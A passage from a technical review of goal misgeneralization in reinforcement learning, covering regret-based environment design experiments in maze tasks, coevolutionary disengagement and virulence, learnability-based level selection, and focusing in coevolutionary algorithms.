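Another version of the theorem applies to a student and teacher near a Nash equilibrium. The student's policy must be within ε of the best response to the teacher's levels, and its regret on those levels must be within δ of its worst-case regret. The student then loses at most ε + δ in deployment. This condition is easier to check because it involves only the final student. But if that student heads for the corner, δ is still large unless the teacher offers levels that expose this behavior.

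The argument also changes when the student cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is at the end of one of two corridors, and the mouse cannot see which but has time to try only one. A policy that always goes left gets no return when the cheese is on the right. Choosing at random minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then about half the return. This regret is called irreducible because no single policy can remove it.

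For hidden levels, the bound is ε + g, where

g = lowest achievable worst-case regret − lowest achievable regret in deployment.

If the corridor maze is the worst case and deployment consists of fully visible mazes, g is about 0.5 and the bound is about 0.52. A mouse that ignored displaced cheese on 60% of its attempts, losing 0.8 each time, would lose 0.48 on average and stay within the bound. Learning can also stall at this point because the teacher then samples only levels where regret cannot fall any further (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024, *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*). In the experiment's three environments, the student sees everything relevant, so g is zero and the results give no evidence about levels where relevant information is hidden.

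### Conditions for using the guarantee

The theorem helps with a real training problem only under three conditions:

- **Access:** the designer can train the student on distinguishing levels, though nobody needs to recognize them in advance.
- **Correct reward:** the reward on those levels expresses the intended goal.
- **Detection:** the teacher finds those levels and uses them while the student still follows the proxy.

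Abdel Sadek and colleagues defend the assumption that designers have access to distinguishing levels before deployment. They argue that simulators and learned models that generate environments let designers train agents in a very wide range of situations. If every available level is non-distinguishing, they accept that another approach may be necessary, such as letting the agent ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

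A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states precisely why access matters. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge badly in some situation outside training, there is an agent that is optimal throughout training, is competent everywhere and has an accurate model of its environment, yet still pursues the wrong goal where the two diverge. Even a perfect optimizer (ε = 0) and a highly skilled agent would not rule this out. Like the first theorem, the lemma shows that such an agent exists but does not show that training would produce it.

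The reward condition can fail in the same unusual levels that the teacher is meant to find. Suppose the designer learned a reward function from examples of mice reaching cheese in the top-left corner. The learned function might reward reaching the corner rather than the cheese. On levels where the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that went to the corner would then have no measured regret and a mouse that went to the cheese would have a lot, so the teacher could end up training mice to seek the corner.

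Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have low error on its training data and still lead to a policy with large regret. They say this happens mainly because the distribution of situations changes as the policy improves. An adversarial curriculum changes that distribution on purpose, so it may make the problem worse, although their result does not concern such curricula.

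In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a few lines of code define the goal exactly, so the reward condition holds by construction. The generator also supplies distinguishing levels in known proportions. The experiments therefore mostly test how rare these levels can become before the teacher fails to find and use them.

### Three environments with a built-in proxy

All three environments are mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. For each square, the generator places a wall with a probability of about 25%.

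| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 200 million steps, 8 runs |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 200 million steps, 3 runs |
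| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million steps, 5 runs |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot then get the cheese. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. The researchers added the duplicates to make the dish an easier goal to learn, which would produce a clearer failure.

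In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward of 1. When keys are scarce, a mouse that likes collecting them behaves almost as it should, because it needs nearly every key it can find. When there are ten keys and three chests, the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it will never use. The two kinds of level are less distinct than in the other environments, since a few spare keys may lie on the way to the chests.

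The experiment compared domain randomization with robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL. The share of the generator's levels that were distinguishing, α, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. The researchers ran each of the two regret-based methods with a sampled estimate of regret and with an exact measure. The sampled estimate is a variant of maximum Monte Carlo that replaces the critic's predictions with the student's current average return. The exact measure also replaces the highest return so far with the true optimum, which a search algorithm can calculate in mazes this small. After training, the researchers tested the students on 256 distinguishing levels.

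Distinguishing levels are extremely rare at the lowest values of α. The training code ran 256 copies of the environment in parallel and collected 128 steps from each before every update. If each copy received a new level after every update, domain randomization used about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. About 16 of those levels would have had displaced cheese at an α of 0.00001, compared with about 156,000 at an α of 0.1.

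Low returns on the test levels could have meant that the students were bad at mazes, so the researchers also checked two other scores. The students did well on non-distinguishing levels, except the Keys and Chests students that had trained only on distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the return under the proxy goal was high where the return under the intended goal was low, so the failing students could still reach the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers instead counted the keys a student was carrying.

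### Where regret-based training worked

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, domain randomization taught the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to avoid this, and in CoinRun the threshold had been 2%, so the safe percentage varies by environment.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the intended goal at an α of 1%, a tenth of the α that domain randomization needed, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was highly resistant to goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive α tested. At the lowest of these values, the random generator would have supplied only about 16 useful levels in a whole run of Cheese in the Corner, but ACCEL could make many variants of each one it kept.

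The levels the teachers chose support the theorem's explanation. Although the teachers had no information about the proxy, they used distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except with the sampled estimate in Keys and Chests.

One objection is that the regret-based methods used more computation. All the methods trained the student for the same number of steps, but for each batch of levels the regret-based methods trained on, they ran about two more batches just to score the levels. Their 200 million training steps therefore required roughly 600 million steps in total. A run in either cheese environment took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor with domain randomization and 80 minutes with a regret-based method.

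Longer runs in Cheese on a Dish partly answer this. With an α of 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped teaching the proxy as training continued beyond 200 million steps. That fits the first theorem, because longer training should reduce ε. But at lower values of α, domain randomization still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Since 1,500 million is more than twice the total number of steps those methods used, extra simulation alone does not explain the difference in that environment. The researchers did not repeat the test in the other two environments.

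In Cheese on a Dish, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly resistant to the proxy when the dish had a single grid, even when α was small. Adding duplicate grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The gap between the methods in this environment therefore depends partly on how strongly the observations favour the proxy. This is also good evidence that the form of the input can influence which goal the network learns when the training reward barely distinguishes two goals, a possibility the first theorem leaves open.

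### Where it failed

The theorem requires no minimum value of α, but in the experiment each method taught the proxy when α fell below some threshold. As distinguishing levels became rarer in the generator, the teacher also selected them less often. Robust prioritized level replay with the sampled estimate was the least resistant of the regret-based methods.

The results also varied with the position of the cheese. The researchers tested one trained student per setting in Cheese in the Corner, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed while moving the cheese through 122 positions. Better teachers and higher values of α produced students that succeeded in more of these positions. But some students did badly in certain positions even though they handled most others well.

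A student that fails badly at even one position is far from a minimax-regret policy. If it loses nearly the whole return at one position in 122, its average loss is less than 0.01, but its worst-case regret is close to 1. High average returns on distinguishing levels therefore show only that a student usually pursues the intended goal, which is much weaker than what the theorem guarantees.

The most serious failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. The sampled estimate depends on the mouse having already achieved a high return at least once, which rarely happens by chance in a maze with only three chests. ACCEL's teacher did not increase the share of distinguishing levels as it had in the other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because it let the teacher follow misleading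 scores further than robust prioritized level replay could.

When ACCEL used the true best return to calculate regret exactly, it resisted the proxy in Keys and Chests at every positive α. The failure therefore came from the regret estimate, not from the environment or the editing. Exact regret cannot be calculated in most applications, and a designer who could calculate the best behaviour on every level might not need reinforcement learning. In Keys and Chests, the calculation compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests, and it works only because the mazes are small and the rules are fully known.

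The smaller loss of reward from following the proxy may also have contributed, although the researchers did not test this. A mouse that ignores displaced cheese gets no reward, whereas a 50-step detour for unnecessary keys reduces the value of a chest by only about 5% at a discount factor of 0.999, unless the mouse runs out of time. If following a proxy causes little regret on most levels, ordinary navigation mistakes can easily cause more.

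### What the edits are allowed to change

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL therefore produced levels with displaced cheese only if the generator did. The researchers then compared this editing rule with three others. The table describes them for Cheese in the Corner, where each edited level results from 12 small changes.

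| Rule for the cheese | Effect on the supply of distinguishing levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it where it is (main experiments) | Can copy them but not create them | Better than the next two rules |
| Move it to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Can create them, but most copies revert to ordinary levels | Worst of the four |
| Leave it in about 35% of edits, otherwise apply the rule above | Can create some and copy some | In between |
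| Always move it to a random square | Creates them freely | Can succeed even at α = 0 |

At an α of 0.01, the second rule sends the cheese back to the corner in 99% of edits, so when the teacher finds a useful maze, nearly all its variants are useless for correcting the proxy. The rule that never moves the cheese did better because it keeps the cheese where it was in the useful maze. When useful levels are rare, copying them seems to be more useful than having a small chance of creating new ones.

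When every edit moved the cheese at random, the teacher filled its buffer with distinguishing levels whatever the generator produced. This worked with both exact regret and the sampled estimate. Success at an α of 0 does not contradict the lemma on identical goals, because the edits bring distinguishing levels into training even though the generator produces none. α alone therefore poorly describes the levels a student will train on under ACCEL.

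This result is encouraging for ordinary uses of ACCEL, whose original maze edits could move the target. But it also makes whoever designs the edits responsible for which failures the search can find. If the edits change only the walls, the search can expose a student that cannot handle dead ends, but it will never expose one that heads for the corner, however long it runs. The designer does not need to know that the cheese's position is the problem, but must let the teacher vary it.

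In a related test, the generator placed displaced cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner, and the researchers then tested the students with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization scored poorly for every size of region. The regret-based teachers still increased the share of distinguishing levels and taught the intended goal in some cases. The theorem does not cover this test, because the teacher could not choose mazes with distant cheese. The students that succeeded had generalized from small displacements to large ones.

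### The return-minimizing teacher

A teacher that minimizes return can fail to correct a corner-seeking mouse, even though the mouse also gets a very low return on levels with displaced cheese. If the set of levels contains even one unsolvable maze, the worst-case return is zero for every policy, so every policy, including the corner-seeking one, counts as optimal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this objective by replacing estimated regret with negative return in robust prioritized level replay and two versions of ACCEL. In Cheese in the Corner, about 18% of random mazes with cheese in the corner are unsolvable. With negative return, unsolvable mazes soon made up about 80% of the buffer for most training distributions. With regret, the teachers quickly removed them.

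The students of the return-minimizing teachers did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels. The paper presents the objective as vulnerable to goal misgeneralization, and its theorem shows that this can happen. The experiment, however, showed a capability failure, because these students had not learned to solve mazes. We can therefore infer little from their results about which goal a competent student of such a teacher would have pursued.

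### Related evidence from 2026

The direct evidence that regret-based training can prevent goal misgeneralization comes mainly from one group's experiments in these three grid environments. Brown and Young studied a similar subject, but their work is not a replication because they trained their agents in fixed stages with no teacher. It is still useful for studying which of several possible goals a network will adopt, a question the first theorem does not address.

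Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in an 8-by-8 maze. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, a known tendency of the type of image-processing network they used.

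This agrees with the effect of the duplicate dish grids. In both studies, features that were easy for the network to learn had a disproportionate influence on the goal it learned. A designer might first look for proxies based on the most prominent features of the observations. However, each agent in Brown and Young's study came from a single training run, and all the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm.

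They also found that an established preference could interfere with a new one. When the second-stage target shared a feature with the first-stage target, the agents came to value the shared feature more strongly, and they valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. By analogy, a mouse that already relies on the corner might learn little about cheese while the cheese stays there, though neither study tested this. If so, early exposure to displaced cheese would be more valuable than late exposure.

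These agents kept their old preferences, but this is not evidence against the theorem. Each training maze in these runs contained only the current target, so an agent lost no reward by still preferring the previous one. A regret-seeking teacher would ideally add mazes that contained both targets, where going to the old one would reduce the agent's reward. A natural next experiment would pair a teacher with a student that already had a strong proxy goal and measure how many such mazes it took to change the student's behaviour.

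Repeating the comparison in larger environments, with several equally prominent proxies and no exact measure of regret, would be a much harder test of detection than the original three mazes. Researchers could start from *jaxgmg*, a public code library with environments and baseline agents for studying goal misgeneralization. Its documentation describes it as unfinished, partly untested research code.

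## Disengagement: when the teacher's levels stop teaching

A teacher can correct a proxy goal only if its levels give different returns for different behaviour. Coevolution researchers used a deliberately simple game to study how such differences disappear.

### The Counting Ones experiment

In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) coevolved two populations, hosts and parasites, each with 25 strings of 100 bits. Every bit started at zero, and the aim was to fill the strings with ones. Each string met five random opponents from the other population and earned a point whenever it had more ones, or half a point for a draw. To produce each member of the next generation, the algorithm picked five strings at random and copied the one with the most points. The researchers could track progress by counting the ones, but the algorithm selected strings only by their points.

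Mutation made the contest uneven. Each bit had a 3% chance of mutating when the algorithm copied a string. A mutating bit had a 50% chance of becoming a one in hosts and a 75% chance in parasites. Without selection, hosts would therefore drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

In a typical run, the populations disengaged between about generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. Every parasite beat every host it met, so all the parasites had the maximum score and all the hosts had zero. Choosing the best of five hosts was then a random choice, and mutation pulled the populations back to about 50 and 75 ones. The parasites got worse too, although they were winning every contest. The populations re-engaged only when an unlikely large mutation bridged the gap.

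Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge later ran a similar version of the game. When mutation produced ones half the time in both populations, the two sides stayed engaged and reached 100 ones. When the rates were 75% for parasites and 25% for hosts, they disengaged, which suggests that the imbalance causes disengagement.

In the original experiment, disengagement was less likely when populations were larger or each string faced more opponents, because strings then met a wider range of opponents. But Cartlidge and Bullock point out that two diverse populations still disengage if every member of one beats every member of the other. By the same reasoning, a student can learn nothing from a level buffer full of very different mazes if it fails all of them.

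### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

The remedy that Cartlidge and Bullock tested, reduced virulence, gives the highest fitness to parasites that lose some of their contests. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the score of the best parasite in that generation. The parasite's fitness is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. Fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ.

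| Score relative to the best parasite (x) | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random seed but lowered the virulence from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250, and the second, long disengagement did not happen. In another run, with a virulence of 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and kept a high number of ones. These are single illustrative runs, but they report the same pattern for mutation rates from 0.5% to 5% and for selection among two to 15 strings. In his thesis, Cartlidge reports that the method also reduced disengagement in more complex problems.

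But parasites that often lose are weaker tests. At low virulence, the populations tended to stay engaged but stop improving before they reached the best solution. The right value of λ also changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a later method that raises virulence when the parasites' average score is below a target of 0.56 and lowers it when the average is above. It produced good sorting networks and maze-navigating agents with much less computation than methods that keep an archive of past opponents.

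The formula works by preventing disengagement. It no longer helps once every parasite wins every contest, because they then all have an x of 1 and therefore the same fitness, whatever the value of λ.

### Levels that give no signal

Environment design usually has only one student, so disengagement depends on whether the student's own attempts at a level turn out differently. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when an attempt goes better than the critic predicted. If every attempt at a level gets the same return and the critic correctly predicts it, the student learns nothing from that level.

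This can happen because the student has mastered the level, because the level is unsolvable, or because the student has never yet solved it.

Disengagement in Counting Ones stopped selection in both populations, but a student can lose the signal on some levels while other levels continue to change its weights. This partial disengagement is harder to notice because average performance may keep improving.

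Even computing regret exactly would not always solve the problem. The teacher could then identify a solvable level that the student always fails, but the student would still get no reward there until it succeeded by chance. *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham) makes the related criticism that regret can lead to levels that are feasible but too difficult for the agent to learn from.

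### What common regret estimates select

The most direct evidence of disengagement in environment design comes from Rutherford and colleagues, who examined which levels the common regret estimates favour. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates to a target using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained with prioritized level replay and assembled 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the regret estimates with its success rate, p, and with the learnability score, p(1−p).

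Learnability is zero for levels that the student always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time. Maximum Monte Carlo, which uses the student's best return so far, did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss, which measures how far attempts exceed the critic's predictions, correlated weakly with learnability. Its scores varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as those it was still learning.

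Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is at fault, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the critic is exact, every success earns 1, and there is no discounting. A success happens with probability p and exceeds the critic's initial prediction by 1−p, while failures count as zero. The average positive value loss at the first step, with all later errors given full weight, is therefore p(1−p), which is the same as learnability. If the two differ greatly in practice, the critic's errors are a likely reason.

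The contents of the level buffers, averaged over training, show the result:

| Source of levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Prioritized level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
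| Selection by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The first four teachers were meant to find the student's weaknesses, but they had largely disengaged because the student could already solve most of the levels they had stored. A few useful levels remained, and these methods performed about as well as selection by learnability on the full range of JaxNav levels. They did worse on the levels that each agent found hardest.

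An average success rate can hide this problem. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge measure disengagement as the difference between the average scores of the two populations. For a teacher and a single student, this measure would be zero if the student always solved half the levels and never solved the rest, even though no level would have any learnability. A designer should instead record how many levels the student solves sometimes but not always.

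### Selecting levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues took the score p(1−p) from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. They interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1−p as the room left for improvement. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, is simple. In JaxNav, after every 50 updates to the student, it:

1. generates 5,000 random levels and runs the student on each for 2,000 steps, without training;
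2. calculates p(1−p) for each level and keeps the top 100;
3. trains the student on random draws from these 100 levels until the next selection.

To test Sampling for Learnability, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and tested the agent on those again. In JaxNav, the method beat domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL on these worst levels. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on levels designed by people, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst random ones. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL also did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, which is good evidence that the score itself matters.

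The same study supports the theory behind regret. Without discounting, 1−p is close to exact regret on a solvable level. When the researchers removed every unsolvable level from JaxNav and selected from the rest by 1−p, this performed about as well as selecting by learnability. When they left the unsolvable levels in, it performed poorly because those levels received the highest scores.

Later work adopted the learnability score. *Kinetix* (2024), which trains agents on physics-based control tasks, uses it to steer the teacher away from levels the agent always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites the older scores' poor correlation with learnability as a reason for using it.

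Mead and colleagues report a less favourable comparison. They used mazes with and without a locked door, as well as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives average success rates on test levels. The Sokoban figures are averages of the published rates for 20 puzzles.

| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
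| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Prioritized level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 52% |

Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and many of the others are hard. Sampling for Learnability draws a new set of random puzzles each time, and an agent early in training will solve very few of them. The other two methods can keep a puzzle after one success, and ACCEL can also make puzzles slightly easier or harder by removing or adding a box. The near-total failure of Sampling for Learnability therefore looks like disengagement caused by puzzles that were too hard. However, Mead and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they reused the settings from the maze experiments without retuning them.

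### The link between virulence and learnability

At the lowest virulence, the formula from Counting Ones becomes

f(x, 0.5) = 2x/0.5 − x²/0.25 = 4x(1 − x).

A parasite wins when a host fails, so for a training level, x corresponds to the student's failure rate, 1−p. Substituting 1−p for x gives 4p(1−p), which is four times the learnability score. Multiplying every score by four does not change the ranking, so a teacher that keeps the top-scoring levels would keep the same ones under either rule.

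This connection is an inference from the two formulas, and neither Cartlidge and Bullock nor Rutherford and colleagues draw it. It is exact only if x is the actual failure rate, but Cartlidge and Bullock divide each score by the best parasite's score. If the hardest level available defeats the student 40% of the time, their rule gives the highest fitness to a level that defeats it 20% of the time, whereas learnability favours the 40% level. The difference disappears if the sample contains an unsolvable level, because the highest failure rate is then 1. Large samples of random mazes usually contain one.

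A middling score also means different things in the two methods. A parasite that beats half its hosts helps selection separate better hosts from worse ones, while a level that one student solves half the time helps reinforcement learning separate that student's better attempts from its worse ones.

Learnability corresponds to the setting at which parasites are weakest, so environment design may have the same drawback. Rutherford and colleagues tried several other scores that were zero for levels the student always or never solved. In JaxNav, performance was best when the score peaked at a success rate of 60% and poor when it peaked at 99%. A score that favoured levels the student rarely solved did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. These results give no sign that harder levels would have prevented stagnation, but the tests measured only performance.

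### How a missing signal could preserve a proxy goal

Suppose a mouse heads for the top-left corner in almost every maze. On one distinguishing level, it runs into the cheese by accident in 2% of its attempts and otherwise gets nothing. The table compares this level with a difficult maze with cheese in the corner, which the mouse solves half the time. For simplicity, every success earns a return of 1 however long it takes, and the critic predicts the average return correctly. The best-return estimate is maximum Monte Carlo at the first step, with negative values set to zero.

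| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Best-return estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult maze, cheese in the corner | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 after the first success |
| Cheese elsewhere | 2% | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0 before the first success, then 0.98 |

A teacher with exact regret would choose the level with displaced cheese, but the difficult maze has almost 13 times the learnability. Any level that the mouse solves more than 2% but less than 98% of the time, including mazes it has nearly mastered, has higher learnability than the distinguishing level.

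The best-return estimate depends on luck. If the mouse succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A new level that scores zero is unlikely to enter the buffer, so it will rarely get 100 attempts. But the teacher also samples many levels. If it sampled 100,000 mazes once each and 1% of them had displaced cheese, the mouse would succeed on about 20 of those 1,000 levels, and those 20 would get very high scores. The estimate should therefore work fairly well in this example, but it does badly when accidental success is much rarer, as seems to have happened in Keys and Chests.

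A lucky success raises a level's score less when the score is learnability. If the mouse happens to succeed once in ten attempts, its estimated success rate is 10% and the level scores 0.09, which is still far below the difficult maze's score.

A low learnability score matters more when the mouse has the wrong goal than when it lacks a skill. Suppose the mouse solves a very long maze only 2% of the time because it navigates badly. Practice on medium-difficulty mazes improves its navigation, so its success rate on the long maze rises and the teacher eventually selects that maze. But practice with cheese in the corner gives the mouse no reason to look for cheese elsewhere. It might even make accidental success rarer, because a mouse that navigates well wanders less. If the success rate on mazes with cheese elsewhere fell from 2% to 0.5%, their learnability would fall from 0.0196 to about 0.005.

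The mouse would then stop getting a training signal from levels where the two goals differ, while the other levels kept rewarding it for reaching the corner. It would become skilled but learn the wrong goal. This argument follows from the scoring rules, and no experiment has tested it.

The danger of disengagement is smallest when the levels change gradually. If the cheese is only a square or two from the corner, a mouse heading for the corner may find it about half the time. A learnability score would then rank those mazes near the top, and training on them might teach the mouse to look for cheese farther from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw some generalization of this kind with regret-based teachers. The danger is greater if pursuing the proxy either doesn't reduce the chance of success or makes success very unlikely, with few levels in between.

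### Ways to restore the signal

General encouragement to explore, the most obvious remedy, may not be enough. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and vehicles to avoid unsafe situations such as crashes. They describe a feedback loop in which a weak policy fails under many starting conditions, so few conditions count as feasible, and training stays away from the harder ones. Domain randomization improved only slightly when a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations was added.

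Their own method focuses training on conditions the agent has not yet managed. In a deterministic simulation, one success proves a condition is feasible, while a failure may only mean that the policy is poor. The method trains a classifier to predict which conditions are feasible and deliberately practises some the classifier rejects. For a hopping robot, it eventually drew a third of its samples from a small gap between two platforms, where the robot learned to stay safe. Across the tasks, the method covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best earlier method, and removing this targeted practice reduced coverage significantly.

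The same approach could expose a corner-seeking mouse, although So and colleagues measured only safety. In Cheese in the Corner, about 18% of the ordinary mazes were unsolvable. Suppose that 1% of all mazes have displaced cheese, that 18% of these are also unsolvable, and that the mouse fails exactly those mazes that are unsolvable or have displaced cheese. Solvable mazes with displaced cheese would then make up about 4% of its failures but only 0.8% of all mazes, so practising on failures would show the mouse about five times as many of them as random sampling would. Most of the practice would still be on unsolvable mazes.

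Partial successes can also provide a signal. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes, starting from the standard deviation of the student's returns on each level. In Craftax, a complex survival game, their version outperformed the other methods. A mouse that sometimes opens one chest and sometimes three would give the teacher a signal. However, a mouse that wastes the same amount of time on keys in every attempt would have no spread in its returns, even if its regret were high. The extended score also gives less weight to levels whose average return is far from the overall average, which could count against a level where an otherwise successful student nearly always fails.

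PAIRED's antagonist helps only if it finds the cheese when the student does not. FARR, an alternative described by So and colleagues, trains a separate policy on each level to estimate the best possible return. Training a policy only on the maze with displaced cheese would not reinforce the corner habit, so that policy might reveal the student's regret where an antagonist with the same habit would not. But FARR requires a whole training run per level, and that run can also fail on a hard level.

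Another option takes less compute but requires the designer to check which levels are solvable. In a maze, a path-finding algorithm can do this without a trained agent. The teacher could then drop the unsolvable levels and score the rest by 1−p, which worked well in JaxNav after the same filtering. This score would be 0.98 for the maze with displaced cheese and 0.50 for the difficult ordinary maze.

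Designers can also keep some random levels in training. In ordinary mazes, Rutherford and colleagues drew half the training levels at random, whereas in JaxNav they drew all of them from the learnability buffer. If 1% of random levels have displaced cheese and none of them enters the buffer, drawing half at random means that only 0.5% of training levels have displaced cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with domain randomization learned the proxy even when the share was several times higher, so random levels alone might not correct the mouse's goal.

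### Goals under learnability-based training

No published study appears to have measured which goals agents learn when a teacher selects levels by learnability, a gap that Abdel Sadek and colleagues pointed out in 2025. They suggested that such curricula may also reduce goal misgeneralization, to the extent that they train agents on levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The high success rates in the learnability experiments do not show which goal the agents learned, because the test levels did not make this distinction.

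Researchers could repeat Cheese in the Corner with learnability as the teacher's score and vary how far the cheese lies from the corner. They would need to record how often the teacher selected mazes with displaced cheese and how often the mouse succeeded on them. Suppose the teacher began selecting these mazes less often than the generator produced them as the mouse improved on ordinary mazes. If the mouse still ran to the corner in the final test, partial disengagement would be a plausible cause. Training a second group of mice with the missing mazes added back would show whether their absence had preserved the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

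## Focusing: when the teacher fixes on a few weaknesses

A student can learn from a level it sometimes solves, but what it learns depends on the weakness the level tests. A mouse could train on thousands of long mazes, solve half of them, and keep improving without ever having to look for cheese outside the top-left corner. Researchers in coevolution call this kind of concentration focusing. Sato and Arita (2005), in *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, define it as the ability of opponents to challenge one another by testing weak dimensions of performance, and treat overspecialization as its danger. A regret-seeking teacher is also meant to test weaknesses, so focusing can help or harm the student.

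### A game with two dimensions

In Anthony Bucci's focusing game, which Funes and Pujals analyse in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, each candidate has two numbers, x and y. A challenger beats the current candidate if it has a higher x or a higher y. For the mouse, x could stand for skill in long mazes and y for skill in finding displaced cheese. In the sequence below, each challenger gains one point of x and loses two points of y.

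| Candidate | x | y | Result of its challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | (starting candidate) |
| B | 6 | 5 | Beats A on x |
| C | 7 | 3 | Beats B on x |
| D | 8 | 1 | Beats C on x |

Every challenger wins, although y falls from 7 to 1. If A challenged D again, it would also win on y. A record of wins therefore shows steady success while one of the two skills nearly disappears.

Both skills can even decline together. If half the successful challengers gain one point of x and lose two of y, and the other half gain one point of y and lose two of x, then x and y each fall by an average of half a point per win.

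Such decay is not inevitable. Funes and Pujals study a simple algorithm that keeps one candidate, changes it at random by at most one unit of distance, and adopts the changed version if it wins. They prove that this algorithm makes progress at a constant average speed in the focusing game. Two thirds of the winning changes lower either x or y, but no change that lowers both can win. By their formula, an average winning change raises x and y by about 0.14 each. Whether decay occurs depends on how much of one skill a candidate typically loses when it gains some of the other.

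Bucci and Pollack (2003) show in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems has the same geometry as games of this kind. In their experiments, focusing in transitive games could cause more trouble than intransitivity, contrary to researchers' expectations.

### Comparing candidates on every test

Adding up test results can hide the loss of a skill. Suppose a designer tests mice on nine long mazes with cheese in the corner and one maze with displaced cheese. The old mouse solves five of the long mazes and the one with displaced cheese, for a total of six. The new mouse solves the same five long mazes and three more but fails the one with displaced cheese, for a higher total of eight. Liskowski and Krawiec make the same objection to averaging, which ignores that solutions often have to master different and unrelated skills.

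The remedy is to compare candidates on each test separately. *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (de Jong and Pollack) proposes an algorithm in which a new candidate replaces an old one only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The new mouse would not replace the old one, because it fails a test that the old one passes.

This works only if the tests cover both skills, so the algorithm also selects tests. It records which pairs of candidates each test separates, meaning that one candidate does better on the test than the other. A changed version of a test replaces the original only if it separates all the same pairs and at least one more. This rule would keep the maze with displaced cheese because it is the only test on which the old mouse beats the new one.

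De Jong and Pollack prove that comparing candidates on a set of tests is equivalent to comparing their underlying skills directly, if the set distinguishes every pair of candidates that any possible test could distinguish. For n candidates, such a set never needs more than n² tests.

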